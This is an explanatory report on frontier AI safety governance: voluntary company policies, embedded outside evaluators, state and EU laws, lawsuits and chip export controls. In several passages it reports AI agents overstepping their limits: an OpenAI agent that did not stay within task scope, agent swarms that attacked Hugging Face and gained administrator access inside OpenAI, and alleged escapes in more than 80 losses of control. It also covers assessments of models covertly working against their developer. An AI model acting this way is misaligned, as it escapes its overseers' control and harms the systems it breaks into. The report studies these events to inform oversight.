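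Testing and reporting spread along with the safety policies. Developers now commonly release a new model with a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, before any of these policies existed. The practice is not universal, and it could lapse. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one only the following month, after researchers at rival companies had criticised the company.

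The quality of safety work still varies widely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asks outside experts to grade the main developers. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranks it first in five of six areas. OpenAI leads in the sixth, risk assessment, because it runs a broader set of tests and works with more outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek received failing grades. xAI and Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments, so a signature is weak evidence of safe conduct.

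Stop conditions have spread mostly as written commitments. The company that would have to stop usually sets the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the policy. Companies do sometimes hold a model back. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. No outside body could have forced OpenAI to make that decision.

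Outside review has improved, but it is not enforcement. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how much its models helped, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic deserves some credit for exposing its reasoning to such criticism, but METR had no power to make it act on the findings.

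A month later, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. Readers cannot know what METR would have written without that condition.

### How the commitments weakened

The companies began to loosen their promises within two years. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, adding that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce any adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written in its own revision that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones.

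Clauses like OpenAI's give the least careful developer influence over all the others. Suppose four companies keep strict safeguards, but each may relax them if a rival does not have them. If a fifth company then releases a dangerous model without any safeguards, all four may lower their standards even though none of them wanted to, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt.

Anthropic made a larger change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropping its promise to pause on its own whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts more weight on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

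Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It had also found the original policy hard to apply. Tests often did not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and a single company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures alone.

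These reasons are serious, and Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2022 when he argued that restraint by some actors only postpones the danger. But they also apply to almost any demanding promise that one company makes while its rivals are free to continue, and Anthropic knew about those rivals in 2023. By Karnofsky's standard, the trouble with thresholds is a good reason to revise a policy, because it reflects something Anthropic learned about testing. The part of the revision based on competition is erosion, because it concerns what Anthropic would give up by keeping its promise.

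The change soon mattered in practice. On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports the study's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the study with Anthropic's policy and personally thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. Under the 2023 version of the policy, crossing a threshold without the matching safeguards would have meant a pause.

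### The promise of embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September as the first step of a wider plan to slow AI development. He promised a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. He wrote that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

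Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the same day. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*.

The negotiations over details went less smoothly. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced terms with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about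 risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The company withholds details of model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

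METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Amodei and Anthropic both compare the arrangement to banking, where supervisors work inside large banks to spot dangerous risks early. But bank examiners answer to a public authority, and the bank doesn't choose them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. METR has some protection because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies. They do give it free access to models, however, and its work would be much harder without that access.

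### What OpenAI granted

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November 2026, with four organisations that study the safety and inner workings of AI models. All four would start with limited assignments:

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
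| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Examine the internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

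These projects are useful. One of the most important things an outsider could check is whether a model's training has taught it to work against its developer. Apollo is allowed to publish unfavourable findings, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a result looks bad. This arrangement is a clear improvement on the approval OpenAI required in June. It also goes further than OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which mostly concerned outsiders who tested particular models and safeguards.

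But the agreements give assessors much less access than employees have. Apollo's team can freely discuss its work only with people OpenAI has approved in advance, whereas an employee can talk to any colleague. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks both restrictions matter because employees point outsiders to problems they would not otherwise think to look for.

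Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that managers ignored a safety warning, but no document recorded this and OpenAI would not confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Zvi, and those are often the most capable ones.

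The largest gap concerns what the assessors are there to do. Amodei's first purpose for embedded evaluators was to check whether a company keeps its own safety promises, and Zvi points out that none of the four assignments does this. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes that OpenAI has too much say over what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

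Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired reached a similar view. One, Mikita Balesni, had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to bargain when Altman had already promised access. Another, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and he called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". Both have reason to resent the company, but they saw the process from inside, and the published terms support their account.

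OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. The agreements may well be a first step. The follow-up with Transluce planned for early 2027 will be an early indication of whether they are, because OpenAI has said it intends to give broader access then.

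Besides Anthropic's example, OpenAI faced pressure from the federal and California governments. It presented the agreements as part of its commitments under a White House accord it had signed in September. California sued it the same week over what the state's attorney general called about 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The race to the top explains Altman's quick promise better than it explains the agreements OpenAI eventually signed.

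### An industry standards body

Outsiders cannot easily compare terms that each company negotiates for itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a common body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-backed standards organisation in July 2026. The three companies were already in talks before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September.

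The new body would turn the companies' public commitments on safety into practical benchmarks and help developers test advanced models before release. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible leaders. The companies had not decided whether the body should evaluate models itself. The US government already has a centre that evaluates models, but people in the industry doubt that it has the expertise or money to examine the most complex systems.

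A promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards means little until someone specifies a test that a model can fail. Common benchmarks would provide such tests and make it harder for one company to lower its standard unnoticed.

The companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA's power comes from the law. It can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to belong to it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. The three AI companies, by contrast, were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch their organisation by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September.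 Such an organisation could expel a member but could not then stop it from training models.

Coverage would also be a problem from the start, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Capture is another risk, because the companies that write the standards would have to meet them. Three leading developers might choose tests that suit their own methods and burden smaller rivals. Government supervision would reduce that risk, and Hassabis's original proposal included government backing.

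### Does leading by example speed up the race?

A company has to be near the front of the AI race for its rivals to care how it behaves. To stay there, it has to keep building more powerful models, which gives those rivals a reason to go faster. Zvi argues that Anthropic therefore starts two races, one towards better safety practice and one towards superintelligence. If even the best safety practice is still inadequate, as he believes, the improvement in safety doesn't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence.

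*Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent*, a post on a forum about AI risk, goes further. It says that the race to the top has failed and asks what Anthropic could have done to convince other companies to stop. The post also notes that Musk founded xAI before Anthropic had released its first Claude model. Claude's commercial success cannot have provoked that rival, at least, so some of the race among AI companies would have happened without Anthropic.

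Amodei accepts that there is a "real tension" in this strategy, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field. He argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead to act on its principles, and that its record vindicates the strategy overall. Anthropic did hold back its first Claude model in 2022, for example, but the race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

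METR's November study found that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed over roughly the year in which Amodei concluded that the industry had to slow down. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said Anthropic had redacted a lot of the study, partly for commercial reasons and partly because fully explaining the speedup could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the redactions.

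Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without Anthropic, so its record cannot settle the argument. Rivals could adopt most of the practices it helped to spread without slowing down, while its own acceleration is a measured harm. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Zvi counts this against him, since a company that can set an example from second place has less need to stay in the lead.

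## Frontier AI laws in the United States and the European Union

A company can't make its rivals copy its safety practices, but a legislature can. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) have turned parts of AI companies' safety policies into legal duties. Most of these measures were weakened on their way to becoming law. Some of the changes look like regulatory capture, some were ordinary compromise, and a few removed rules that weren't worth keeping.

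### The bill California vetoed

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, was the most demanding measure, but it never took effect. It covered any AI model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. A violation that caused harm could have cost the developer 10% of what it spent on computing power for training, and a later violation 30%.

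OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill, arguing it would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Anthropic asked for amendments and got several. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and a provision that would have let the state fine a careless developer before any harm or imminent danger. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

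In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains that he was wary of detailed rules at that time because nobody knew what form the risks would take. An early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. This uncertainty is a fair reason to leave out detailed technical requirements, but a weaker reason to stop the state from fining carelessness, since a general duty of care doesn't require lawmakers to predict how the harm will happen.

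Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a law with the same 10²⁶ threshold, whose main duties apply to even fewer companies. His stated reason therefore can't explain much of the difference between the two bills. The industry's opposition to strict duties probably explains more, though the veto alone doesn't prove regulatory capture.

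### What SB 53 kept

In September 2025, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main duties apply to developers that pass the 10²⁶ threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with every new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessment of the risk from using models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

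The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the causes that qualify, including expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. According to Jones Day (2025), the law's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who noticed something alarming might have to rely on other laws.

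So each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can fine it for breaking its commitments, which is an improvement over a voluntary policy. But the maximum fine for one violation is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. The revenue test is also a poor guide to danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no customers would not have to write a framework, although it would still have to report on its models and any critical incidents.

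SB 53 does not ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, and it does not require independent audits. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required a yearly independent audit, with the results going to the attorney general. As a possible explanation for the change, the analysis cites a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposing a separate auditing bill. The groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it had no common standards or rules of conduct.

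They had a point, since only a few organisations can examine a frontier model competently. That could justify delaying the audit requirement by a year or two, or starting with a smaller audit, but SB 53 left the requirement out altogether. This suggests that the change was a compromise, and that the rule was sound but premature.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after its sponsors had agreed to replace most of the text with language close to SB 53. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no such ban and caps the fines at $1 million and $3 million. But it requires developers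 to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53, and creates an office to oversee developers.

Technology companies and investors had lobbied Hochul against the original version of the act. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also chose the act's main sponsor in the state assembly, Alex Bores, as its first electoral target. Matching California's law had a public benefit, because working with two sets of definitions would have taken companies time without making anyone safer. But consistency can't explain the tenfold cut in fines, which still differed from California's afterward. Among the state laws, this is the clearest case of the industry weakening a rule for its own benefit.

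By contrast, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 and sent it to Governor JB Pritzker, who signalled that he would sign it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill largely copies SB 53 but requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, examines the company's internal controls, and describes any significant departure from the law's requirements. State officials can read the report, and the public gets a summary.

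OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. This counts against the simplest theory of capture, in which leading companies resist every rule that would bind them. But the bill's audit is fairly mild. It mainly checks whether a company has complied with the law and followed its own framework, so a company could pass by following a weak framework.

### Auditors without a duty to be audited

California returned to auditing with SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 together with AB 1405. CIO Dive says AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The final version of SB 813 has little in common with the first proposal.

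An early version would have let approved private bodies certify AI models. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, the certificate could have protected a developer from liability in lawsuits over harm from the model. This was a bad rule because a developer could have paid for a certificate and then used it as a defense against people its model had injured. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

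By July 2026 the bill would instead have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards for auditors to apply. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not master every field in which companies use AI. TechNet warned of a patchwork of state rules, pointing to similar but separate schemes in Ohio and Connecticut. Both objections were reasonable in themselves, but these groups had also opposed compulsory audits on the grounds that no standards existed, and the commission would have written such standards.

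The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, does not include a commission. A state agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risk. Working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies, will advise the agency. The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

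The auditors may take payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. A company can still reward a lenient auditor with more work, so public money would make auditors more independent. Investigations are also expensive. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney.

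| Measure | Who it covers | Main duty | Compulsory outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train | Don't release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yearly |
| SB 53 | Developers over 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it | None |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Almost the same as SB 53 | Almost the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports | None |
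| SB 315 | Developers of large models with over $500 million in revenue | Almost the same as SB 53 | Yearly |
| SB 813 | Auditors who seek state designation | Show competence and independence | None |

### The attempts to stop the states

Some politicians and companies have tried to end state regulation through federal preemption, a national law that overrides state ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had urged congressional leaders to remove the ban, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters also failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill late that year.

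President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, though, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

Companies that operate in fifty states have a legitimate interest in one set of rules. But the 2025 ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so the public would have gained little in return. If it had passed, it would have been close to a pure case of regulatory capture. According to The Next Web, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has pointed out that several companies that now want rules had tried to get rid of most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

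In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law called the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year and give it unredacted records. The auditor would judge both whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. A federal centre could discipline bad auditors and refer violations to the US attorney general. As drafted, this audit is stronger than the one in Illinois.

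Amodei made his own proposal in the same month. He compared frontier AI to aircraft and argued for these federal rules:

- A qualified third party tests every model above a set amount of compute for its risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.
- The government can block or reverse the release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk in one of those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism.
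- Developers protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

In a second essay that autumn, Amodei wrote that any federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care, even if they had obeyed every regulation. Zvi agrees with both points and would accept preemption of frontier rules only where a federal law covers exactly the same issues. But he doubts that compulsory risk reports would do much by themselves, because he can't see how to write the requirement so that a determined company couldn't game it.

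Anthropic already does much of what Amodei wants the law to require, so his rules would cost some of its rivals more. That is a reason to check the details for favouritism, but it isn't evidence against the rules. Anthropic also asks to keep its own liability, which a company seeking protection from the public would be unlikely to do.

OpenAI has also moved towards regulation. It calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become a national standard. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told the Guardian in August that he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, and that he expected it in early 2027. So far, Congress has set neither minimum requirements nor a limit on what states can require.

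### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers much more than frontier models, but one part applies to general-purpose AI. Since 2 August 2025, every developer that puts such a model on the European market has had to document it, give information to businesses that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, belongs in this category.

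In late 2023, after lobbying by European developers including Mistral, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing these duties with companies' own codes of conduct. The other negotiators accepted lighter rules for smaller models but kept binding ones for the largest, which was a defensible compromise.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the duties into specific steps. Independent experts drafted it with advice from companies, researchers and campaigners. A developer that signs promises to write a safety framework, define unacceptable levels of risk and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators for its riskiest models. Signing is voluntary but makes it simpler for a company to show that it is obeying the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond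 the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order developers to reduce risks, and restrict models or withdraw them from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American state has comparable powers over frontier developers, but the Commission's are only a few months old, and there is almost no record of their use.

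An amending law known as the digital omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed another part of the Act, the duties on "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants. Most were due in August 2026 and now start in December 2027, while those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start in August 2028. More than forty European companies had asked for a two-year delay. They had a good argument, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. Both the lobbying and the late standards contributed to the delay, which has little effect on catastrophic risk because it left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

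### The first attempts at enforcement

SB 53 had an early test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had treated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had released it without them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". Such ambiguity helps a company because SB 53 holds it to a framework it wrote itself.

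The law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack in July. Most of the incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. Under such a law, the first warning may come only after people have died.

In August, OpenAI itself asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. It wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This would correct a bad rule, but the suggested definition is narrow because it leaves out attacks on the developer's own systems. California says that swarms of OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Such an attack may be a better warning that a developer is losing control than an attack on a third party.

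California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's long-standing laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly removed safeguards from dangerous models while training and testing them, although it had assured the public that it kept such work under strict control. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

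According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state learned this through an investigation that used subpoenas, which suggests that such powers can reveal information that SB 53's reports do not. Even so, Bonta says OpenAI answered the subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

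OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI, but a court might count violations very differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works, which could matter much more.

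In November, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, also used this kind of law to prepare a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable method of controlling their systems and "must be stopped". A court order stopping them would go further than any of the new AI laws, but the groups would have to persuade a judge to use a consumer-protection statute to halt an industry.

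### One framework for the law and another for the company

Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that a company will give the state one document and use another "for real" if it has to.

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less in their legal frameworks than in their voluntary policies. Suppose a developer wants to promise to fix any serious security flaw within a week, but expects to miss the deadline occasionally. If the promise is in a voluntary policy, a miss is only embarrassing. If it is in the legal framework, each miss could cost the company up to $1 million, so its lawyers will suggest promising a fix "within a reasonable time" instead. The law then enforces that weaker promise, and the one-week deadline stays in a voluntary policy that the company is free to change.

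Keeping two documents is not necessarily dishonest. If every public ambition were legally binding, companies might stop publishing them, and outsiders would lose a standard to hold companies to. The legal framework also gives regulators a minimum that a company can't abandon quietly, because it must publish any significant change and the reasons for it. But the minimum will stay low as long as companies write it themselves. Auditors with the power to judge whether the framework is adequate, as in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, would help more than auditors who only check compliance.

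### No limit on capability

None of these laws limits how capable an AI system may become or how much compute a developer may use to build it. SB 1047 would have come closest, but it regulated safeguards and release without setting a ceiling. A developer that crosses a compute threshold in these laws takes on more duties, such as reporting, but can continue to use more compute.

Europe's power to withdraw a model is the strongest in force, but it applies only to the European market, so a developer could still train the model in the United States and use it there. Amodei's proposal would let a government block a release, and he accepts that stricter measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

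Rules about release also come too late for some of the worst dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. If a company used such a model to design an even more powerful successor, SB 53 would require it to send California periodic summaries of the catastrophic risk, but not to stop.

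## Controls on advanced AI chips

Governments already use trade policy to limit the computing power available to some AI developers, nearly all of them foreign. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It relaxed the restrictions several times in 2025, mostly for commercial or diplomatic reasons, and by late 2026 it was tightening them again.

### A narrow supply chain

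An AI developer needs skilled people, data, algorithms and chips. Chips are the easiest of these to control because they are physical objects that customs officers can count, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them. People can move, and data and algorithms can cross a border in seconds.

Very few companies can make the best AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and AMD, Google and a handful of others design most of the rest. Nearly all of these companies depend on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and supplies it with data. Outside China, three companies make almost all HBM. A few allied governments can therefore cut off most of the supply of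 advanced AI chips.

China's difficulties show how hard this chain is to copy. Without ASML's best machines, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. That is a quarter as many as Nvidia, but Huawei's chips are much weaker, so they would provide less than 4% as much computing power.

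### How the rules tightened

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad controls in October 2022. They required a licence to sell China chips above a certain performance level or equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with a chip whose slower connections to other chips put it just under the limit. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, roughly processing power per unit of chip area. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third parties.

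Under American pressure, Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, but the three countries' rules did not match. Quartz's *China gets around U.S. chip export rules, lawmakers warn* describes a congressional investigation that found Chinese companies had legally bought $38 billion of advanced equipment in one year, 66% more than in 2022. Foreign suppliers sold some of it to Chinese firms that American companies could not supply. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which is now the main limit on Huawei's production.

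The Biden administration's last measure, the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, was far broader. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but exempted eighteen allies and capped how many chips most other countries could receive. It also controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

### Why the rules loosened

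The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners.

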